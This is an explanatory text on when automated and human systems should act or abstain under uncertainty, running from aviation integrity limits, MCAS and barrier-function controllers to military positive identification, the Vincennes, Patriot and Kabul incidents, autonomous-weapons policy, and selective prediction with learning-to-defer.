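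A warning also has to arrive in time. ICAO allows ten seconds between a dangerous position error and the alert on an APV-I approach, and six seconds on a Category I approach. An airliner on approach at 70 metres per second covers 420 metres in six seconds.

This caution makes the service unavailable more often. EGNOS positions are within 3 metres horizontally and 4 metres vertically at least 95% of the time in the main service area, far inside the alert limits. But the protection level has to cover errors that are hundreds of thousands of times rarer, so it will often rule out an approach that would have gone well. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere after solar eruptions make this worse by making the corrections less certain.

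EUSPA promises that the risk of losing vertical guidance in any 15 seconds stays below 1 in 10,000 in the core of the coverage area. ICAO's standard is 8 in a million, about 12 times stricter. ICAO still lets national authorities publish approaches that rely on such a service if they plan for the interruptions. This trade is reasonable because an interrupted approach usually means climbing away and trying again, whereas an undetected position error close to the ground can destroy the aircraft.

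### Visibility limits for landing

Landing rules grade authority by how far the pilot can see. Instruments beside the runway measure the runway visual range (RVR), roughly the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. Below a set decision height, the pilot may continue only with the required view of the runway or its lights. UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(90) Instrument approach procedure*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, gives these limits:

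| Category | Decision height | Minimum RVR |
|---|---|---|
| I | 60 m or higher | 550 m |
| II | 30 to 60 m | 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 30 m, or none | 175 m |
| IIIB | Below 15 m, or none | 50 m |

Each step down in permitted visibility requires better equipment and training. When the RVR is 400 metres, a crew and aircraft approved for Category II can land on a suitable runway, while those approved only for Category I must wait or divert. What an aircraft may do in fog therefore depends on what it and its crew can do without a clear view.

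The numbers are based partly on experiments with pilots. UK CAA's *GM1 SPA.LVO.100(c),(e) Low visibility operations* describes simulator research and flight trials in which most pilots needed to see the ground references about three seconds before reaching decision height. About one second was enough with an automatic landing system that keeps working after a fault. Most pilots also needed to see at least three consecutive lights of the approach or runway lighting to judge their sideways position and movement.

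RVR measures only the air, but it works as a measure of perception because pilots pass eye tests and see about equally well. A driverless car cannot rely on a roadside visibility reading in the same way, because its lenses may be dirty.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS had full authority even when its only source of information was badly wrong. The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous generation of 737s and are mounted higher and further forward. They make the control column feel too light when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, as it is near a stall. Boeing added MCAS to restore the heavier feel that regulations require. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted only when the pilot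 was flying by hand with the flaps up.

The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, according to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees. The pilot could counter this with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer counter the stabiliser with the control column alone.

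Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Its faulty sensor was a replacement that someone had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, after a sensor failure set off the same function.

The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS did not use. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a cockpit message when the two sensors disagreed, but the message worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

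The redesigned software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also disables a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as airspeed changes. Boeing based the threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller threshold would disable MCAS during normal manoeuvres, while a much larger one would let it act on false readings. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software.

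When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the software cannot tell which, so it cannot simply switch to the good one. Disabling MCAS is acceptable here because the aircraft can fly without it. In FAA tests, the MAX's stall behaviour met the regulations with MCAS on or off.

Boeing also reduced what MCAS may do when the sensors agree. It now acts only once per steep-angle event, and it must stop while the pilot can still counteract it with the control column. These limits still protect the aircraft if both sensors give the same wrong reading, which comparing them would not reveal. Sensors can fail together, as they did on Air France Flight 447, when ice blocked several airspeed sensors at once.

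MCAS still depends on a single sensor if the electronics detect a broken circuit in the other. It then has no second reading to compare for the rest of that flight. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS's authority is capped, so such a failure could cause only one limited command.

### Controllers that use an error bound

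A robot can also recalculate its permitted commands many times a second from a bound on its current perception error. The most developed method uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A filter checks each command u and, where necessary, replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

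Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, h is its distance from a keep-out zone in front of the wall, and α(h) = 0.5h. At 4 metres from the zone, it may approach at up to 2 m/s. If its estimate of that distance could be wrong by 1 metre, the true distance might be only 3 metres, so the filter should allow at most 1.5 m/s. If fog widens the possible error to 3 metres, the limit drops to 0.5 m/s.

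*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) generalised this idea to systems that estimate their state with machine learning. Its method requires each command to be safe for every true state consistent with the estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the approach on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. When the possible error is large, a command that meets this requirement may not exist, because every available action might be unsafe in some state that the robot cannot rule out.

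Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, proposed a filter that can be designed without knowing how large the estimation error will be. It adds a safety margin to the condition above, and the margin grows with how strongly commands affect h. An error in the estimate causes an error in the command. If the command error stays below a level γ₁, the robot stays in the original safe region. If the command error reaches a larger value d, the robot may cross the edge. For one simple choice of margin and α(h) = h, however, h cannot fall below −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), where γ₂ is a second design setting. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.25, h cannot fall below −0.25 if the command error is 1, or below −1 if it is 1.5.

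Safety therefore degrades gradually, which is better than a guarantee that disappears once the error exceeds its assumed maximum. Checking whether the robot will stay clear of the wall still requires a bound on the error, which is needed to compute the size of the intrusion. Nanayakkara and colleagues also prove that their filter exists whenever an ordinary one does, but the proof assumes that commands have no upper limit, which isn't true of real brakes and motors.

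Robust filters can also be too cautious. Suppose a pole stands almost directly ahead, and the robot cannot tell whether it is slightly to the left or right. Steering left is correct only if the pole is to the right. A filter that requires a single command to be safe in both cases may stop the robot, even though a decisive turn in either direction would probably clear the pole.

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) tried to avoid this indecision. Their filter uses the worst case for how the robot will drift if left alone, but the best estimate for which way a command will push it. The robot therefore commits to a side. However, the filter's condition alone no longer guarantees safety, so the software runs a further check after choosing a command. A command that passes is safe for every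 state within the error bound.

Rober and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate this filter and refined it on simulated journeys to make it intervene less. In simulations of a simple vehicle moving in a plane and of a quadrotor drone, both versions prevented collisions, while the other robust methods either failed to do so or were overly cautious. On a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, the neural version got through a field of obstacles despite errors in the position estimate that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter. The neural version has no formal guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from these tests.

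A perception contract is a written statement of how accurate a perception system must be under given conditions, such as "when the aircraft is within 5 metres of the runway centreline, the camera's estimate is within half a metre of the truth". Engineers first prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if the contract holds, then test whether the camera meets it. The proof and the tests can be done separately, and a failed test shows which condition needs work.

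Run-time assurance pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted backup. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety, and switches to the backup before that becomes impossible. If the vehicle's position is uncertain, the monitor has to check the worst position within the error bound, so the backup takes over earlier when perception is poorer.

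### When the bound is wrong

These methods' guarantees depend on the error bound being true. In the wall example, suppose the designer assumes a maximum error of 1 metre but the robot overestimates its distance by 2 metres. The filter calculates everything correctly and stops the robot when the estimated distance to the keep-out zone is 1 metre, but by then the robot is already 1 metre inside the zone.

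The error bound in satellite navigation is unusually well founded because engineers understand the main sources of error and ground stations at known positions check the signals continuously. A camera system has no comparable reference on an ordinary street. Its designers can estimate a bound from test data, but even if that bound held in 99.9% of tests, a robot that updates its estimate ten times a second would have an error outside the bound about once every 100 seconds on average. Bad weather could make these failures much more frequent or bunch them together.

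A bound on position error covers only obstacles that the system has detected. If the system misses a pedestrian, it has no position estimate to add a margin to, and the filter will let the robot drive on. The stopping-distance rule has the same weakness if R is the range at which the system usually, but not reliably, detects people. The detector that missed most pedestrians at night in the tests by Mahin and colleagues worked from single images. A moving car gets many images of the same person, which improves its chances, but its designers would have to show that misses do not persist from one image to the next before using the usual detection range to set a speed.

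## Positive identification before the use of force

A soldier may see a lorry clearly in good weather and still not know whose it is. A list of permitted conditions or a measure of sensing quality can't establish ownership, so armed forces also set a standard of evidence for each attack. The US military calls its standard positive identification (PID).

### The wording of the standard

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may fight and within what limits. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, they reflect national policy as well as law and can forbid attacks that the law allows. For instance, a government might withhold a weapon to avoid escalation. Under the standing US rules of 2005, a commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a specific measure restricts it. A positive identification requirement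 narrows that freedom, because soldiers must establish what a target is before they attack it.

US forces adopted positive identification (PID) for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) quotes the definition on the cards that troops carried in Iraq: "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". A fuller definition comes from CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction on limiting civilian damage that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, issued in February 2009. Citing that instruction, the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), define PID as "reasonable certainty that a functionally and geospatially defined object of attack" is lawful to attack under the law of war and the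 current rules of engagement. The attacker must know what the target does and exactly where it is. Commanders, weapons operators and intelligence analysts share the duty to establish this.

The method puts no number on "reasonable certainty", although it does put numbers on the effects of weapons. In a later edition of the instruction, the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the first three levels of analysis are meant to keep the chance of serious wounds below 10% for an unprotected person standing in the open. That edition's definition of PID lists kinds of evidence, such as recognition by eye, electronic signals, replies from identification transponders and biometric data, but gives no level of certainty. Staff must establish PID when they develop the target and again just before the attack, and without it the damage estimate stops. According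 to a footnote based on feedback from operations, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets.

When nobody knows what a building is for, the default is to protect it. The 2009 slides include buildings of unknown function among the objects that forces should not strike. The Joint Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009) also lets a command put a site on its no-strike list before confirming what the site is. Only the regional commander or a designated representative can normally take a site off the list, with exceptions for urgent targets and for troops under fire from the site.

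Governments sometimes demand more than reasonable certainty. A 2013 United States policy for strikes on terrorism suspects away from active battlefields required "near certainty" both that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. UPR (2016) reported these requirements after a court ordered the document's release.

### Firing in self-defence

PID establishes what a target is, but soldiers may also use force because of what someone is doing. Under the standing US rules, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, so the decision to attack depends almost entirely on identification. Troops may use force against anyone else only in response to a hostile act, such as an attack on them, or hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

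A unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit. Neither extra restrictions on a mission nor the method for estimating civilian damage reduces that right. If time allows, troops should warn a hostile force and give it a chance to withdraw. A ship's crew doesn't have to find out who launched an incoming missile before defending the ship.

This exception matters for any restriction based on PID, because people who wrongly believe they are under attack can fire without meeting the PID standard. That belief also depends on perception. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb. An observer may see the digging clearly but misjudge the intent, and has less time to check than someone planning an attack in advance. A stricter PID standard would not prevent that mistake.

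### What the law requires when there is doubt

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a headquarters with a drone over the target and hours to spare must do more to verify it than a patrol under fire.

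Under Article 50, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52 makes a similar presumption about objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether soldiers are using a school must presume that they are not.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of these articles, which would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, because states have long attacked targets despite some doubt. The diplomats who drafted the protocol never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. They turned down a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to presume that a person was a civilian until there were "reasonable grounds" to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

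Several states have since limited the presumption. The British military manual applies it only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. Britain and France also declared, when they ratified the protocol, that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine presumed civilian status for objects but not for persons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, by contrast accepts the presumption for persons but reports no agreement on one for objects.

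The United States never joined the protocol. The 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual* denied that the two presumptions bind all states as customary law, but it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The Pentagon moved closer to the protocol in July 2023. The revised manual tells commanders to presume people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives, but it still sets no level of certainty for that judgment.

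### Should the required certainty vary?

Schmitt and Schauss argue against a single threshold of certainty. They say the word "positive" in PID misleads soldiers by suggesting one, when the law requires a judgement that depends on the circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, likewise says in its 2009 guidance that the standard of doubt must reflect the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision would cause to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

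Schmitt and Schauss express the trade-off as

V_DE · P_DE > V_UH · P_UH.

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight of the unintended harm to civilians if the target is not military, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. P_DE is the product of the probability p that the identification is right, the probability k that the weapon kills or damages the target, and the degree n to which doing so brings about the desired effect. P_UH is the probability of misidentification, 1 − p, multiplied by k.

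When the target is a person, k is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. Writing V for V_DE and U for V_UH, the condition becomes nVp > U(1 − p), or

p > U / (U + nV).

If the expected military gain nV equals the harm U, the attacker must be more than 50% sure. If the target is a junior fighter and the gain is only a quarter of the harm, the requirement rises to 80%. If the target is a commander and the gain is four times the harm, it falls to 20%. The machine-learning rules in the next section set thresholds in much the same way, according to how bad each kind of error is.

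The best reason for a fixed minimum level of certainty is that, without one, Schmitt and Schauss's formulas would permit a strike on someone who is probably a civilian, as long as the person might be important enough. They warn against applying the formulas mechanically, since nobody can measure the values precisely, and they accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But a 20% chance that the person is a valid target, if based on good intelligence, is not speculation, so their minimum may not rule out such a strike.

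The legal philosopher Adil Haque sets a higher minimum, which he calls reasonable belief. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be solid enough to justify forming a belief at all. The requirement can rise above that minimum, depending on the circumstances. A soldier who sees three armed men posing no immediate threat should be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. If the men seem about to kill many more people than that, reasonable belief is enough. Haque's moral premise is that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who goes on to kill.

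Geoffrey Corn, a specialist in military law, proposes fixed tiers of proof borrowed from the US law of police searches. Conventional military targets would require only reasonable suspicion, objects that are normally civilian probable cause, and civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting a preponderance of the evidence. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, Corn suggests something like clear and convincing proof. Tiers are easier to teach and audit than a formula, but they don't account for differences in value between targets in the same tier.

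Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law, and their account may well describe existing law better. But a fixed minimum of evidence has a practical advantage as a rule for controlling decisions. The commander who wants to attack usually also estimates the attack's value. A commander who fears a massacre will set that value very high, and without a minimum, the evidence required falls as the value rises. With a minimum, however, a commander must sometimes hold back from a strike that would have saved lives.

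### What one detection is worth

All of these standards require an estimate of how likely an identification is to be right, which depends on how common valid targets are as well as on the recogniser's accuracy. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2%) are valid targets. With 95% sensitivity, it flags 190 of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 490 of the other 9,800. Only 190 of the 680 flagged objects are valid targets, so a flag is right about 28% of the time.

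The same calculation is easier to extend when written in odds. Before the software assesses an object, the odds that the object is a valid target are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The software is 19 times as likely to flag a valid target as any other object (0.95/0.05 = 19), so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. The new odds are about 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28%.

The result depends heavily on the mix of objects. In an armoured column where 90% of the vehicles are valid targets, a flag raises the odds that a vehicle is valid from 9 to 1 to 171 to 1, so flags are right more than 99% of the time. On a city street where 2% are valid, the software would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for its flags to be right 95% of the time. Testing the software on equal numbers of tanks and buses is therefore a poor way to estimate how often its flags would be right in a city.

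More evidence can solve the problem if it is independent. If a second detector with the same accuracy also flags the object, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. A third flag raises them to 140 to 1, or 99.3%. However, all three detectors would flag only 86% of the valid targets, so requiring all three flags would miss the rest.

Looking three times through the same camera does much less. Suppose that four-fifths of the false alarms, or 392, come from objects that always look like targets to that camera, such as a water tank on a pickup that resembles a rocket launcher. Three looks remove nearly all the other false alarms, but these 392 remain. If the camera's misses are random, only about 171 real targets are flagged all three times. An object flagged three times then has a 171 in 563 chance of being a valid target, or about 30%, barely better than after one look. An operator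 who knows only that the system has "confirmed" the target three times may assume that the figure is 99%.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship's captain fired two missiles at the plane.

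Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight correctly. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One also reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected may have played a major part.

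The captain did not need PID (reasonable certainty about what the aircraft was). The rules of engagement allowed him to fire in self-defence if the aircraft showed hostile intent, as an F-14 diving at the ship would have. The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. But most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so its failure to answer those was no evidence that it was a fighter.

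A gate that read the Aegis data directly would have had better information than the captain did, but it would still have needed a rule for deciding which flight paths and signals amount to hostile intent.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns of the Iraq war, the system itself misclassified the aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The radar had detected a real object, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight met the system's criteria for one.

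The British board of inquiry found those criteria too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those that Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic challenge and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery also had no working link to its headquarters, which might have given it a fuller picture of air traffic in the area. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired under the rules for self-defence.

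On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. The board called for more involvement by operators, who had been trained to trust the software.

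### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota parked in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American commanders expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

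Drone operators followed the car for about eight hours. They saw the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, visit a building that they linked to the Islamic State group and load containers that they took for explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The operators had seen the car and the containers clearly enough on camera but drew the wrong conclusions about them.

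General Frank McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said the strike was based on reasonable certainty, the PID standard. The military also described the strike as self-defence against an imminent threat. Lieutenant General Sami Said of the US Air Force investigated and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although he considered the child easy to miss.

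The watchers had eight hours, far longer than the Patriot crew's minute, but they interpreted each stop in the light of the same initial suspicion, so the stops were not independent confirmations. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a team to challenge the identification. Such a team helps most if it has its own sources. Asking the aid organisation's neighbours about the car would have provided more evidence than another hour of the same video, but the commanders believed they did not have time.

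### How PID differs from a machine's threshold

A PID decision and a confidence threshold both block an action until the evidence is strong enough. With PID, people judge each case as it arises. Often several people in different places are involved, and they can ask for another source or reject a report that seems odd. A machine's developers or commanders set its threshold in advance for a whole class of cases. The software applies the threshold consistently and is unaffected by fear, but it cannot detect when a case is unlike those they had in mind.

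PID can combine a picture with a radio intercept, a biometric match or a local person's account, whereas a recogniser's score reflects only the inputs its designers gave it. The wider range of evidence is useful only if people weigh it correctly, and the crew of the Vincennes had correct data but acted on a false report. Developers can measure a recogniser's error rate by testing it in realistic conditions, but nobody can run a commander's judgement through 10,000 recorded cases in the same way.

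In both cases the gate is most useful when waiting does little harm. A drone watching a parked car can often stay overhead, and a commander who isn't sure can decline to strike. A battery that detects an approaching missile must fire or risk being hit, so it may have to act on weaker evidence than would justify a drone strike. A person or machine that overestimates the urgency of a drone strike will accept that weaker evidence, much as the commanders did in Kabul.

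### Policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 edition, covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons exempt from this review include certain human-supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks on bases and ships.

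The directive also requires realistic testing and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. These rules resemble an operational design domain (ODD) with a fallback. The directive sets no minimum probability of correct identification, so the reviewing officials have to decide how reliable each weapon's recognition must be.

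Supporters of machine identification argue that it could spare civilians. In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the US government said that automated identification could help forces strike military targets more accurately. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can risk holding its fire when in doubt because it has no life to protect. The Vincennes case partly supports this argument, since the crew's fear apparently distorted what they reported. But a machine can be programmed to defend something else, and the Patriot software was protecting its battery when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

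Critics point out that the law often depends on things a sensor cannot easily measure. A rifle doesn't make its owner a combatant, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. In 2021 the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, with limits on the rest. The critics' objection is weaker for warships or incoming missiles, which have distinctive physical signatures, although the Patriot cases show that software can misidentify those too. Comparing machines with soldiers would require error rates for both under battlefield conditions, which armed forces rarely publish.

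States took up the question again in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons. Before the meeting, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described it as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years.

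Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its content and legal status open. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using AI in targeting. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the consensus rule. That rule lets any state keep a required level of certainty or human control out of the text by objecting to it.

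## Selective prediction and the mathematics of abstaining

Under positive identification (PID), a commander judges how much certainty an attack requires. In selective prediction, machine-learning researchers calculate the equivalent threshold, the chance of error above which a model should abstain. The engineer C. K. Chow introduced the idea in 1957 for character-recognition machines, and Chow's rule for setting it is still the starting point.

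### Chow's rule

A delivery robot at the kerb has detected no approaching vehicle. Let p be the probability that one is coming anyway. A wrong crossing costs C_E, deferring costs C_D, and a correct crossing costs nothing. Crossing therefore costs pC_E on average, which is less than the cost of deferring when

p < C_D / C_E.

If an error carries a loss of 20 and a deferral a loss of 1, the robot should defer when the probability of error, p, is above 5%. At p = 3%, the expected loss from crossing is 0.6, so the robot should cross. At p = 8%, it is 1.6, so the robot should defer.

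The robot only needs to know which side of the cut-off p falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If it estimates p at 0.5% when the true value is 3%, it still makes the right choice, but mistaking 8% for 4% changes the decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. They proposed using several thresholds, related to the classes the model has to tell apart.

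Researchers now apply the same rule to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident the model must be before answering. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points. Abstaining then scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 20 less, which gives the same 5% cut-off for the chance of error as in the robot example.

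*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to meet whatever target the user states in the prompt. The target is for the average accuracy of the answers given, which is easier to meet than Chow's condition on each answer because near-certain answers can make up for doubtful ones.

### Deferring to a particular expert

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same cost. If a remote operator takes over the decision, however, the cost depends on how likely that operator is to get it wrong. Work on learning to defer therefore counts an expert's cost as the expert's own errors plus a consultation fee, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). If the operator's chance of error on input x is e(x) and the fee is F, the robot should defer when

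p(x)C_E > e(x)C_E + F.

In fog, the robot might have a 15% chance of error and the operator, watching the same poor picture, 12%. If an error counts as a loss of 20 and asking the operator as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 3 for crossing and 3.4 for deferring, so the robot should not ask. On a clear day, an unfamiliar vehicle might give the robot a 10% chance of error and the operator only 1%. The expected loss is then 2 for crossing and 1.2 for deferring, so the robot should ask. A model trained only to abstain would give up the fog case first, because its own error rate is higher there, whereas a model trained to defer would learn that the operator is more useful on the clear day.

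To train such a model, developers need records of the operator's decisions as well as the correct answers. Ordinary training methods also need the loss, the penalty that training minimises, to change smoothly, but here it jumps whenever the model switches between acting and deferring. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) therefore uses smooth substitutes for the true loss, chosen so that minimising the substitute also leads to the best deferral rule. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses one part of the model to estimate the probability of each answer and another to estimate each expert's chance of being right.

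A deferral rule learned from one operator may not suit another. If a tired night-shift operator replaces the one in the training records, e(x) rises and the robot defers too often. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies how a system can keep learning while the available experts change.

### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot, and suggest choosing an acceptable error rate instead. Let g(x) be 1 when the system acts on input x and 0 when it defers, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, E[g(x)]. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

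R = E[ℓ g(x)] / E[g(x)].

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. For a small example, take ten decisions ranked from most to least confident, in which the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong:

| Decisions executed | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Selective risk if all errors ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
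| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Plotted against coverage, the error rate stays at zero up to 40% coverage and then jumps to 20%. Adding two correct decisions lowers it to 14%, after which it jumps to 25%, dips to 22% and ends at 30%. With thousands of decisions the curve becomes smooth, rising from left to right if the confidence score is useful and staying flat at about 30% if it is useless. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the decisions, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

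A perfect ranking would allow 70% coverage with no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces the gap between real and perfect rankings to five sources: inputs that are ambiguous to any model, a model too limited for the task, scores that rank inputs badly, chance variation in a finite sample, and flaws in implementation or changes in the data.

An operator can set a penalty for deferring, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system acts when the chance of error is below a cut-off and defers when it is above. The cut-off can be higher than the maximum selective risk, because selective risk is an average over the cases where the system acts. If half of a robot's crossings carry a 0.5% risk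 and half carry 3.5%, the average is 2%, so a 2% limit on selective risk would permit every crossing, including those at 3.5%.

### A threshold with a guarantee

An engineer can't read the true selective risk off a test, because a small sample may contain unusually few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It uses calibration data, which are labelled examples kept back from training. (Their purpose here is to set the threshold, and the confidence scores need not be well calibrated.)

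The method ranks the calibration examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the n examples above the threshold and the k errors among them. It then finds the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have been a rare piece of luck, with probability δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage, and otherwise a higher one. Because it examines several thresholds, it divides δ by their number. The result is a threshold and a bound on its selective risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

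When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Showing with 99.9% confidence that selective risk is below 2% requires 342 error-free decisions at a single threshold chosen in advance. If the method searches 13 thresholds, as it would with 5,000 calibration examples, the number needed rises to 469. Showing with the same confidence that a robot makes fewer than one wrong crossing in 10,000 requires about 69,000 error-free crossings, even with a single threshold.

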